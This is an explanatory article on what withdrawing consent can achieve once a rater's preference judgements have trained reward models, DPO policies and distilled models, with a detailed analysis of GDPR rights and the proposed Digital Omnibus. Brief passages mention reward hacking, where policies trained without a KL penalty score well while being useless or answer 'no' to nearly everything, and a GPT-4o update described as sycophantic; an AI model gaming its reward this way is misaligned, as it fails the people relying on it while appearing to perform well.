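# Withdrawing consent after preference data has trained a reward model

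## How does one person's rating end up inside an AI model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI language models on people's judgements of what those models write. Usually, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developer gathers thousands of these choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score predicting how much people would like it. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Most chatbots in wide use have gone through some version of this process.

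A rater is anyone whose judgement of AI outputs is used in training. Raters sometimes ask a company to stop using their data, for example after a contractor leaves a project or a chatbot user looks at the privacy settings for the first time. Data-protection law gives many of them rights over that data. But by the time they ask, training may already have turned their choices into small changes in the numerical weights of one or more models. What a withdrawal can still achieve depends on where the data has gone.

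### Raters and their records

Many raters are paid annotators whom a data vendor recruits and manages for the developer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 40,000 samples that the chipmaker NVIDIA built using two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, which supplied over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, for which a vendor hired 3,603 people at $28 to $90 an hour. The median annotator contributed 67 of the dataset's 233,319 judgements, each on a set of four responses. For training, a developer can break each judgement into comparisons, which each record a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice between them.

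Other raters are volunteers. Visitors to the public website Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for a winner. LMArena (2025), which runs the site, released 140,000 of these conversations with their votes. Ordinary users of a product also give ratings when they click thumbs up or thumbs down. Each click rates a single response instead of comparing two, but it can still influence training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the model GPT-4o used thumbs data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal.

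Users cannot tell from a rating button how their rating will be used. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, notes that some applications train models on this data and others use it only for evaluation. The balance of human and AI-generated judgements in the newest models is also unknown, so it is hard to say how much any group of raters contributes to them.

At its simplest, a comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label of 0 or 1 (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*). Real records contain more information. NVIDIA's annotators also marked how much better one response was and justified their choice in 10 to 50 English words. MultiPref, a dataset described in *ResponseRank* (2025), also includes separate judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the time the annotator spent.

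The rater's ID is the most important field for withdrawal, because without it nobody can pick out one person's comparisons from everyone else's. Practice varies, even on the same website. When LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 Arena conversations, each carried an anonymised user ID and a timestamp. The key fields that LMArena lists for the 2025 release include a vote ID and a session ID, but no user ID. A session ID links the votes in one continuous conversation, but does not link them to the same person's votes from the following week.

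An annotator ID makes it possible to withdraw one person's ratings, but it also makes that person easier to profile. Zhang and colleagues told their annotators to leave out names and contact details so that nobody could trace the data to an individual. The released records still group each person's choices, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used them to estimate separate preferences for 2,387 annotators. CoVal, an experimental OpenAI dataset on the values behind people's preferences, reveals more about raters' opinions. In the records displayed on the hosting site Hugging Face, the same annotator ID appears under a question about giving up beef and one about immigrants and jobs, both times with a ranking and the rater's reasons in their own words.

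### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is typically a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a number instead of text. Given a prompt x and a response y, it returns a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests, connects these scores to human choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If responses A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two, 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions.

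Training adjusts the weights to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, it computes a loss, −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), and shifts the weights to reduce it. If the reward model already scores the rater's choice one point above the alternative, the loss is 0.31 and the push on the scores is mild. If it scores that choice one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the push is almost three times as strong, because the push grows with the probability the model gave to the opposite choice.

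The effect of one comparison on the weights depends on their values after all the earlier comparisons. No block of weights holds only one rater's influence, and the finished reward model contains no list of raters from which a developer could delete a name.

Some newer reward models replace this formula. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a large language model that NVIDIA trained to write out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, score each one's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and give the pair a ranking from 1 to 6. The training penalised the distance between these numbers and the reference scores in the preference data, so the model still learned to match the judgements in that dataset.

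### From scores to behaviour

The language model that produces the responses is called the policy. During reinforcement learning the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is:

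maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Because a reward model is an imperfect predictor, a policy trained without the penalty can end up producing responses that score well but are useless. In some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with an automated judge supplying the reward, a low β produced models that answered "no" to almost everything. However, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a later NVIDIA model, reports removing the penalty entirely.

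At this stage, the policy trains on scores for new responses and doesn't use the original comparisons directly. A rater's choice affects the policy only through its effect on the reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shorter route and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It keeps the logistic formula but replaces the reward model's score with a quantity computed from the policy:

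score of y = β × log( policy's probability of y / starting model's probability of y )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. One choice can produce several training pairs. For example, Zhang and colleagues' DPO experiments used four responses per prompt and paired the chosen one with each of the other three. DPO uses these comparisons to directly adjust the weights of the model that people use, so when someone withdraws consent, there is no separate reward model to correct or discard.

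### One comparison in five places

NVIDIA has published enough about its models for readers to trace the likely route of a comparison made by an annotator Scale AI recruited for HelpSteer3. Few developers have published this much. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

**The vendor's record.** The comparison starts as an entry in a vendor's system. The vendor has to know who its annotators are to pay them, so the link between a person and her ratings is most direct here. The vendor can delete the entry with ordinary database work, but that doesn't remove copies the customer already has. Lambert reports that under a typical contract, the vendor delivers data every week.

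The developer then processes its own copy of the ratings into a training dataset. NVIDIA, for example, collected three to five independent ratings per sample on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three that agreed most, and averaged them. It discarded the sample if those three lay more than two points apart. Suppose four people give ratings of −1, 1, 1 and 2. The procedure drops the −1 and rounds the average of the others to 1. If the person who gave the −1 withdraws, training is unaffected because that rating was already dropped. If someone who gave a 1 withdraws, the remaining ratings are −1, 1 and 2. These span three points, so the whole sample is discarded, including the other people's ratings.

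A row is easy to delete from the dataset if it still has a rater ID, but deleting it there does not remove it from copies other people have made. NVIDIA, for example, published HelpSteer3-Preference under a licence that lets anyone copy and reuse it.

NVIDIA trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano on HelpSteer3, along with a subset of the Arena votes and some synthetic safety data. Once a reward model is trained, it contains no separate record of a person's rating to delete. The developer can discard the model, train another, or try to alter its weights. Reward models are also used outside reinforcement learning. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes using one for quality filtering, so raters' preferences can help decide what other material a model trains on.

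NVIDIA then trained Nemotron 3 Nano, the policy, against that reward model. Deleting the reward model afterwards would not change the policy, which can run without it. A developer can take a policy out of service and return to an older one, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The full rollback took about 24 hours and removed every change in the update along with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. A rollback helps a particular rater only if the older version predates that rater's data.

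A person's rating can also influence later models, because developers use existing models to train new ones. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA trained one version of the model with RLHF on an existing dataset, then used it as one of three "teachers" for a further version, the student. In this process, called distillation, the student writes a response and training adjusts it, word by word, towards the probabilities that the teacher would have given. This step uses no preference comparisons. Yet on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard v2, a test of chat quality, the student's score rose from 40.6 to 71.0 in 52 steps, while direct RLHF took 160 steps to reach 71.2. The other two teachers, one for mathematics and one for a mix of tasks, may have contributed, but the paper credits creative-writing ability to RLHF. Deletion at this point would mean finding and treating every model built from the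 earlier ones. A developer that has published its data or weights may not know that some of those models exist.

### What removal would have to achieve

A rater who writes "please delete my data" could be asking for three different things. Deleting the record means erasing the comparison from the files that hold it. Stopping future use means leaving the comparison out of all future training runs. Removing influence means changing or replacing the models already trained on it so that they no longer reflect it.

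A developer can do any of these and neglect the rest. It can erase every file but keep selling access to the model trained on those files, or exclude a rater from all new training while keeping the old dataset in an archive. The order can also matter. Liu and colleagues' method for adjusting a reward model trains it against the comparisons whose effect the developer wants to undo, so a developer that has already erased those comparisons cannot use the method.

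The standard for removing a withdrawn rater's influence is a clean retrain, meaning the model that the same training would have produced without that rater's data. For a reward model, this requires reprocessing the dataset without the rater and training again from the same starting point. For a policy, it also requires repeating the reinforcement learning with the new reward model. For a distilled student, the teacher has to be retrained in this way first. Two runs on identical data can still end with different weights, because the order of the data and the responses that the policy samples depend partly on chance. A clean retrain is therefore better thought of as a range of likely models than as one model, and formal definitions of unlearning make that idea precise.

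Even a perfect clean retrain leaves a trace of the rater, because it removes only her comparisons and keeps the other raters' unchanged. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from their current models, often in successive rounds; Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2. A rater's choices in one round help shape the model whose responses other raters see in the next. If she had never taken part, they would have read different responses and made different choices, which nobody can now reconstruct.

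## Does a rater have a legal right to take a rating back?

In the European Union, a rater often has a right to have a rating deleted, but the strength of that right depends on the company's legal basis for using the rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. One is consent, which a rater can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If the company relies on another basis, the rater may have to argue for deletion, and sometimes she cannot insist on it.

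A rater's rights also depend on location. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, wherever their raters live, and covers organisations elsewhere when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An annotator in Kenya who works for an American vendor and an American lab will generally have no GDPR rights over her ratings, though Kenyan law may give her some rights. Vendors like NVIDIA's recruit in dozens of countries, so a single dataset can contain ratings from people with different rights.

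### Is a rating the rater's personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A rating clearly relates to the response being rated. It is less obvious whether it also relates to the rater, but two judgments of the EU Court of Justice nearly settle that question.

In *Nowak* (C-434/16), decided in 2017 under the GDPR's predecessor, an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The professional body refused because it did not consider the script to be personal data. The EU Court of Justice disagreed, holding that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments were therefore the candidate's personal data. The Court added that they were also information relating to the examiner.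 A rater is in much the same position as that examiner, since she marks someone else's work and the mark records her own judgement. But the remark about the examiner was only an aside, because no examiner had asked for anything.

*EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), from September 2025, is more direct. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that a personal opinion expresses a person's thinking and so is necessarily closely linked to that person. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, therefore did not have to analyse each comment's content, purpose and effect to show that it related to its author.

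The ruling in *Nowak* clearly covers a comparison that comes with written reasons. A bare click is a harder case, because an annotator who follows detailed guidelines to decide which of two programs runs correctly is arguably applying the lab's standards and expressing no view of her own. But examiners also follow marking schemes, and that made no difference in *Nowak*. Researchers have also estimated individual annotators' preferences from their bare choices taken together. It is safer to conclude that a rating is the rater's personal data for as long as someone can link it to her.

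### When the lab has only a rater number

The SRB had replaced the commenters' names with codes before it sent the comments to Deloitte, and it kept the key. Lawyers call such data pseudonymised. The Court held that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key. For a recipient like Deloitte, they are personal data only if it has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the commenters.

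Suppose a vendor sends a lab a file of comparisons by "annotator 4127". The file is personal data for the vendor, which pays this person and so knows who they are. Whether it is personal data for the lab depends on whether the lab can identify them. The lab could have a way to do so if its contract lets it ask the vendor who 4127 is, for example when it suspects fraud, if it shares a dashboard or chat channel with the annotators, or if the records include a demographic survey or free-text reasons that reveal the person's identity. Without any such means, the lab has a reasonable argument that its copy is not personal data, in which case the annotator's rights would not apply against the lab. That argument is weaker if the lab publishes the file, because the Court has also recognised that data can become personal when it reaches someone able to identify the person.

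Even where the lab's copy is personal data, the lab may be unable to tell which records belong to a given person. Article 11 then doesn't require it to collect extra information just to answer her request. Her rights of access and erasure apply again if she supplies that information herself, so keeping a note of her rater number would help an annotator who may want to withdraw later. Arena's 2025 release lists no user ID, so this would be difficult for a volunteer there, who would have to recognise her own conversations.

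### Who has to answer the request

The duty to respond falls on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. A company that runs a chatbot and collects its users' thumbs-up clicks is clearly the controller of those clicks. When a lab gets its ratings through a vendor, it is less clear who is responsible.

The vendor is the controller of its own payroll records. For the ratings, the lab usually decides the purpose, because it chooses the prompts, writes the guidelines and decides what to train. The vendor then looks like a processor, an organisation that handles data on a controller's instructions. If the vendor also sells the same comparisons to other customers, or uses them to score its annotators, it becomes a controller for that use. The same definitions apply when a company pays someone else to gather text from the web. For that situation, a consultation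 draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises assessing the organisations' roles case by case (*Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, 2026).

A lab cannot avoid being a controller just by leaving the names with the vendor. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took on door-to-door visits (C-25/17), the Court held that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data. This also limits how far a lab can rely on *EDPS v SRB*. If the vendor is the lab's processor, it holds the key to the codes on the lab's behalf, and the lab can hardly claim to be an outsider that received anonymous data.

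The rater rarely sees the contract that would settle these roles, so she should write to both companies. If they are joint controllers, she can exercise her rights against either. If the vendor is a processor, it must help the lab respond to her request. If the vendor is a separate controller and erases her data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

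### How the legal basis changes the right

A rater is freest to withdraw when the company's legal basis for using her data is consent. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, she can withdraw at any time, and the company must make withdrawing as easy as consenting was. Article 17(1)(b) then requires it to erase her data unless it has another legal ground for the processing. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB advises that a company may not switch from consent to another basis after running into problems. Consent suits volunteers best, because they can decline without losing anything. However, a signed consent form for a study doesn't prove that the organisers rely on consent under the GDPR, because research ethics may require the form even when the legal basis for using the data is different.

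A rater has much weaker rights when a company processes her data under a contract instead of with her consent. Article 6(1)(b) of the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract with her. A vendor can reasonably rely on this basis to record a rater's work and pay her for it. She has no right to withdraw or object, but she can still demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data for its purpose or processed it unlawfully.

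Training is harder to justify under the contract. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the Court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the main purpose of the contract. beck-live's *Digital Omnibus* applies the same restriction to AI, accepting a contract as the basis only where the processing is genuinely necessary for it. An annotator's contract is usually with the vendor, which can pay her in full whether or not the lab trains on her ratings. This weakens the argument a lab might make that training is necessary because producing training data is the whole point of her job.

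That leaves legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), as the most likely basis for a lab's use of paid ratings and for a company's use of clicks from its product. Under the conditions the EDPB sets out, the controller or a third party must be pursuing a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's own interests and rights must not outweigh it. One consideration is what people expect. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that people generally do not expect companies to train models on their data, which counts against the company. That argument holds for someone whose old forum posts end up in a training set, but it is much weaker for a paid annotator, who knows what her ratings are for. A product user falls somewhere between, since a rating button tells the user little about how the click will be used.

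If a company uses a person's data on this basis, she can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no overriding grounds, Article 17(1)(c) requires it to erase the data. Until the objection is resolved, she can require the company to store the data without using it.

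An annotator might object because a published dataset groups her answers under one ID and an acquaintance could recognise her. A general dislike of the company would probably not be sufficient grounds. The company would struggle to find compelling grounds for keeping one person's stored comparisons, since it would lose little by deleting them. The median annotator in Meta's dataset supplied about 0.03% of the judgements. The company has a much better case when the objection concerns a model that would be expensive to retrain.

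Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, health and certain other sensitive matters. Written reasons for ratings, like those in OpenAI's CoVal dataset, can reveal political opinions. To process reasons that do, a controller subject to the GDPR would need one of the exceptions in Article 9 as well as an ordinary legal basis. The most natural exception is the rater's explicit consent, which the rater could later withdraw.

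### Why a worker's consent is doubtful

Consent counts under the GDPR only if the person gives it freely, meaning she can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. The EDPB's guidelines on consent treat consent in employment as problematic because a worker who depends on an employer is unlikely to feel free to refuse. Many annotators are self-employed but can face similar pressure, because a vendor decides who gets onto the next project and an annotator who declines the current project's terms earns nothing from it. Another factor, under Article 7(4), is whether a company has made a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need.

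A rater can be better off if her consent was invalid. If the lab had no other legal basis, it processed her data unlawfully from the start, and Article 17(1)(d) entitles her to erasure for that reason alone. The lab also loses the protection that Article 7(3) gives to processing done before a valid consent was withdrawn. Labs therefore have good reason not to ask workers for consent when they could rely on legitimate interests. Consent can also be withdrawn, as beck-live notes. A vendor could still obtain valid consent for something truly optional. For example, it could let annotators choose, at the same pay, whether a lab may train on their ratings or only use them for evaluation.

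### What withdrawal means for a model already trained

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal "shall not affect the lawfulness of processing based on consent before its withdrawal", so a rater who withdraws today cannot make last year's training unlawful. The law can be read in two ways on what happens to the resulting model.

A developer can argue that withdrawing consent affects only later processing. On this view, training on the rater's comparisons was processing that ended with the training run, and the finished model is the product of a lawful act. The developer must stop using the stored comparisons but may keep the reward model and the policy. Otherwise, the rule that withdrawal leaves earlier processing lawful would protect very little, because a developer that had relied on valid consent could lose everything it had built.

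On the other reading, the sentence protects only processing done before the withdrawal. After that, if storing the model, running it or using it to train another involves the rater's personal data, the lab needs a legal basis other than her consent.

The second reading is closer to the wording, which does not permit future use. But it matters in practice only if the reward model holds the rater's personal data, which is a separate and difficult question. If the model contains nothing that relates to an identifiable rater, running it does not process her data, and the lab may keep using it under either reading.

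The two readings do not differ on the comparisons themselves. Suppose a lab starts training a reward model on 1 March, a rater withdraws on 3 March and the run ends on 5 March. Her consent covers the first two days, but not any further pass over her comparisons, let alone next year's reward model. The GDPR ordinarily gives a controller up to a month to respond to a request, extendable by two more months for complex requests, but the controller must erase the data without undue delay. A rater who withdraws before training begins therefore gains far more than one who withdraws a week after it has finished.

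### When a controller can refuse to erase

The exceptions to the duty to erase in Article 17(3) cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. A vendor may have to keep records of what it paid an annotator for tax purposes, and either side may need her ratings in a dispute over unpaid work, but neither reason allows a lab to continue training on those ratings.

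Labs are most likely to turn to the research exception. The GDPR's preamble interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, so a commercial lab can qualify. But training a reward model for a product does not become research because the company calls itself a research lab. The exception also applies only where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and the researchers must have safeguards in place. Deleting one person's data from a dataset with thousands of annotators will rarely have that effect. A study that follows 50 people over time to see how consistently they judge has a stronger claim, and so might a team that must preserve the exact data behind a published result.

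The exception also does not restore withdrawn consent, so a lab that keeps the data for research still needs a legal basis for using it.

The Commission has proposed a definition of scientific research that could affect these distinctions. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the definition's apparent removal from the member states' early draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

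### The Digital Omnibus

That definition was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The most important provision for raters is a new Article 88c of the GDPR, which would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. EAIF's (2026) statement on the proposal lists the conditions as the usual balancing test, extra safeguards, data minimisation and an unconditional right to object. A rater would not have to give grounds relating to her particular situation, and the lab could not override her objection by citing compelling grounds of its own.

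The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their position on this more than once. In April 2026 they opposed adding Article 88c, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. A draft of 21 May restored language allowing AI developers to rely on legitimate interests, according to Tar and Newman (2026) of the news service MLex. On 21 October the Council agreed its negotiating position, which includes a revised version of the provision as Article 88bis.

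Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reports that the Council agreed to let companies process personal data to develop or run an AI system on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent but still subject to the balancing test. The right to object in Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. This is the ordinary right to object, which requires particular grounds and lets the company refuse in some cases, so the Council offers less on this point than the Commission did.

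For paid annotators, though, the Council's text might add a right to object. Article 21 does not currently apply to processing based on a contract. If the Council's text extends it to every legal basis, annotators whose ratings a company uses under a contract would gain that right. The privacy group noyb (2026) argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* that the right would apply anyway and that the Council has added no real safeguard. That is correct for processing based on legitimate interests. For contracts, it depends on whether a court would read the new article as widening Article 21 or merely repeating it.

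noyb's main objection is that the Council would make almost any use of personal data lawful so long as it happens in the context of AI. It expects companies' commercial interests to prevail over people's rights as a rule, even for data that people entered decades ago. A September draft, which Dunkel (2026) quotes in *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*, provided that such processing "may be carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller". noyb takes wording of this kind to decide the balance in advance. Cornelißen takes the new article to leave the balance open, because the test is built into Article 6(1)(f), to which it refers. If Cornelißen is right, the change would mostly write down what many developers already do. Some governments had objections of their own. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that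 Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology in a law that otherwise avoids them.

Supporters argue that developers need clear rules. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomed the Commission's version in principle as a way to reduce legal uncertainty. Ireland, which led the Council's negotiations, expects lower compliance costs and more innovation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Aura Salla, one of the two MEPs in charge of the file, told a conference that Europe would never have leading technology companies unless it allowed them to use data. These arguments concern AI training in general, where developers may have no practical way to ask for consent from everyone whose words they use.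 They are weaker for raters, because a company or its vendor can ask raters directly.

The Council kept the GDPR's definition of personal data but added an Article 25a on pseudonymisation, a less prominent change that could matter more to annotators than Article 88bis. According to Cornelißen, pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the person, but it would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. Organisations that process data on another's behalf would always remain under the GDPR. This would write much of *EDPS v SRB* into legislation and give labs a reason to buy comparisons with the names already removed. A lab that could not identify annotator 4127 would then not have to erase its copy of her comparisons.

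The Council's text also has a narrow exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, where that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would not cover a dataset made by deliberately asking people about their political values, so its makers would still need explicit consent or another Article 9 exception.

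Workers may find it harder to use the rights they keep. The Council would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for access to personal data, and an annotator may need to make an access request to find out which of her ratings a company still holds. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

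None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and only then can the two institutions start negotiating a final text with the Commission. Salla and her co-negotiator, Marina Kaljurand, disagree openly about how far to loosen the GDPR, and in October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments from other members. Until the negotiations with the Council and Commission finish, the current Articles 7, 17 and 21 apply to a rater who withdraws.

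## Does the duty to erase reach the trained model?

When a rater has a right to erasure, the company must delete her comparisons from its training data. Whether it must also change a model already trained on them depends on whether that model still contains personal data about her. An ordinary reward model outputs only a score, so it probably does not contain such data, and the company would only have to delete the comparisons. This is less certain for models that can reproduce text.

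### Erasing the comparisons

Many organisations struggle to erase even ordinary database records. For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 764 organisations told 32 data-protection authorities how they handle erasure requests. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average" and found recurring problems with deleting data from backups. Some organisations were using weak anonymisation instead of deleting data.

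A lab might try the same thing by removing the rater's number and keeping her comparisons. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about her, or infer something specific and meaningful about her from it. Replacing "annotator 4127" with a new code would not prevent her record from being isolated, because 67 choices under one code almost certainly form a unique record. The lab would then have to show that nobody could realistically use that record to single her out.

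Removing the code altogether unlinks her rows from one another, but a prompt about her own life or a distinctive written reason could still identify her. Deleting the rows is simpler and safer. The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final criteria may differ.

### When a trained model counts as anonymous

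The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and a model can be anonymous even if its training data was not. Under the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if, for every person in its training set, the likelihood of obtaining their personal data is insignificant, whether by extracting it directly or by querying the model.

Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must take into account the cost, the time, the available technology and any other information that would help. A model that only a few employees can access may therefore need less testing than one that anybody can download.

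Some models can never count as anonymous because their purpose is to provide information about people in the training data. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to imitate their voice. For other models, regulators decide case by case, using evidence the developer must supply. Evidence that a model resists one kind of attack does not show that it resists others. If the documentation does not show that the developer took effective measures to anonymise the model, a regulator can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

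The opinion also covers models whose developers had no legal basis for the training. If such a model retains personal data and the developer then uses it, regulators decide case by case how far the original breach makes that use unlawful. If another company uses the model, regulators should consider whether that company checked where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found an infringement. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach should not affect its operation.

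Regulators can still act against the unlawful training itself by fining the developer or ordering it to erase part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate.

Training that relied on valid consent remains lawful after a rater withdraws that consent. A rater who has changed her mind therefore cannot rely on the opinion's analysis of unlawful training, although one whose consent was never valid can. When valid consent is withdrawn, the anonymity test determines whether the lab needs a new legal basis to keep running the model.

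### Can a language model store personal data at all?

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that storing a language model is never processing personal data and that nobody can demand erasure from the model itself. Language models split text into tokens, which are usually fragments of words, and learn how those fragments relate to each other. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which Hamburg regards as a fact about language and not about any particular Mia Müller. In its view, people keep their rights over what goes into and comes out of a chatbot built on the model.

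The Hamburg data protection authority knew that researchers had extracted training text from language models. It argued that such attacks require expertise, money and access to the original training data to check the results, and that some may be illegal in Germany. In its view, these attacks might therefore not count as means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

The argument about tokens is not convincing as a general rule, because a model can reproduce one passage exactly while losing nearly everything else. Hamburg points out that no key can restore a model's whole training set, unlike an encrypted file, but a person who asks for erasure is concerned only with her own data. The EDPB accordingly held that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Germany's federal regulator, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information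 from their training data verbatim.

The argument about effort is also getting weaker. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people in supposedly anonymous data. Hamburg's conclusion is easier to defend for reward models, since a model that outputs only a number cannot reproduce text from its training data.

### Applying the test to a reward model

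Suppose a lab has trained an ordinary reward model on comparisons from several thousand people, including annotator 4127. The lab can first ask whether the model is designed to provide information about her. The model predicts what raters in general prefer, so it is not. A personalised reward model, which takes a rater's ID as an input and predicts that person's choices, would fail this test as long as someone could connect the ID to her.

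The lab then has to consider what an attacker could learn about 4127's choices from the reward model. The model cannot list them, so an attacker would already need a prompt and both responses, and could then compare the responses' scores. If response A scores three points higher than B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 95% chance that a rater prefers A. An attacker who knew that 4127 had judged this pair could guess that she chose A.

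That guess may not depend on her data. The EDPB's draft suggests checking whether the same inference would be possible without the person's records, which for a reward model means comparing it with one retrained without them. If the retrained model also scores A about three points higher, the guess reflects what raters generally like. The EDPB gives the example of someone who reads that green is a popular colour and infers that Connor likes green. The inference is about Connor, but the original statement is not his personal data. If A's lead disappears without 4127's comparisons, however, the reward model reveals something about her choice. This is more likely for an unusual prompt that only she rated than for a common type of question.

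An attacker might instead want to know whether she was a rater at all, which could matter if her work was confidential. This attack, called membership inference, can work with only a score. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), by the French data-protection authority CNIL, describes a neural network that recognises household appliances from energy use. If only a few homes in the training data have a particular appliance, the network may be much more confident about those homes than about others, and an attacker can use the difference to work out which homes were in the data.

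A reward model might similarly produce unusually large score gaps on comparisons it was trained on. But a large gap would show only that somebody's comparison was in the dataset. To connect it to 4127, the attacker would also need to know that she had judged that pair. The attacker could learn this from a published dataset with rater IDs, but that dataset would also include her choice, making an attack on the model unnecessary.

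A lab that has tested its reward model and documented the results therefore has a good case that the model is anonymous with respect to its raters. The case is weaker if the dataset is small, if a rater's prompts are very unusual, or if the model writes a critique before giving a score. A model that writes critiques could repeat a rater's own sentences if the lab trained it on the reasons raters wrote. The likelihood of obtaining personal data from the model must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so failing this test for one rater is enough to bring the model under the GDPR.

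### Applying the test to the policy

A policy trained with reinforcement learning is not trained on the rater's comparisons themselves, so no prompt could extract from it the fact that rater 4127 preferred A to B.

DPO trains the policy directly on the comparisons, so the policy could memorise passages from them. An attacker with the weights of both the policy and its starting model could also calculate the score that DPO assigns to each response. This would expose the rater's choices about as much as a reward model does, though the attacker would again need to know which pairs she had judged.

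The text of a comparison can pose a greater risk to other people than to the rater. Suppose a prompt asks for a letter of complaint about a named doctor who missed a diagnosis. If the policy later repeats the doctor's name and the accusation, it reveals personal data about the doctor, who may be able to demand erasure, but nothing about the annotator who chose between two drafts of the letter. A chatbot user who writes about her own illness and then clicks thumbs up is both the rater and the person the text describes. She has a stronger claim over the prompt than over the click, so she should ask the company to erase the conversation as well as the rating.

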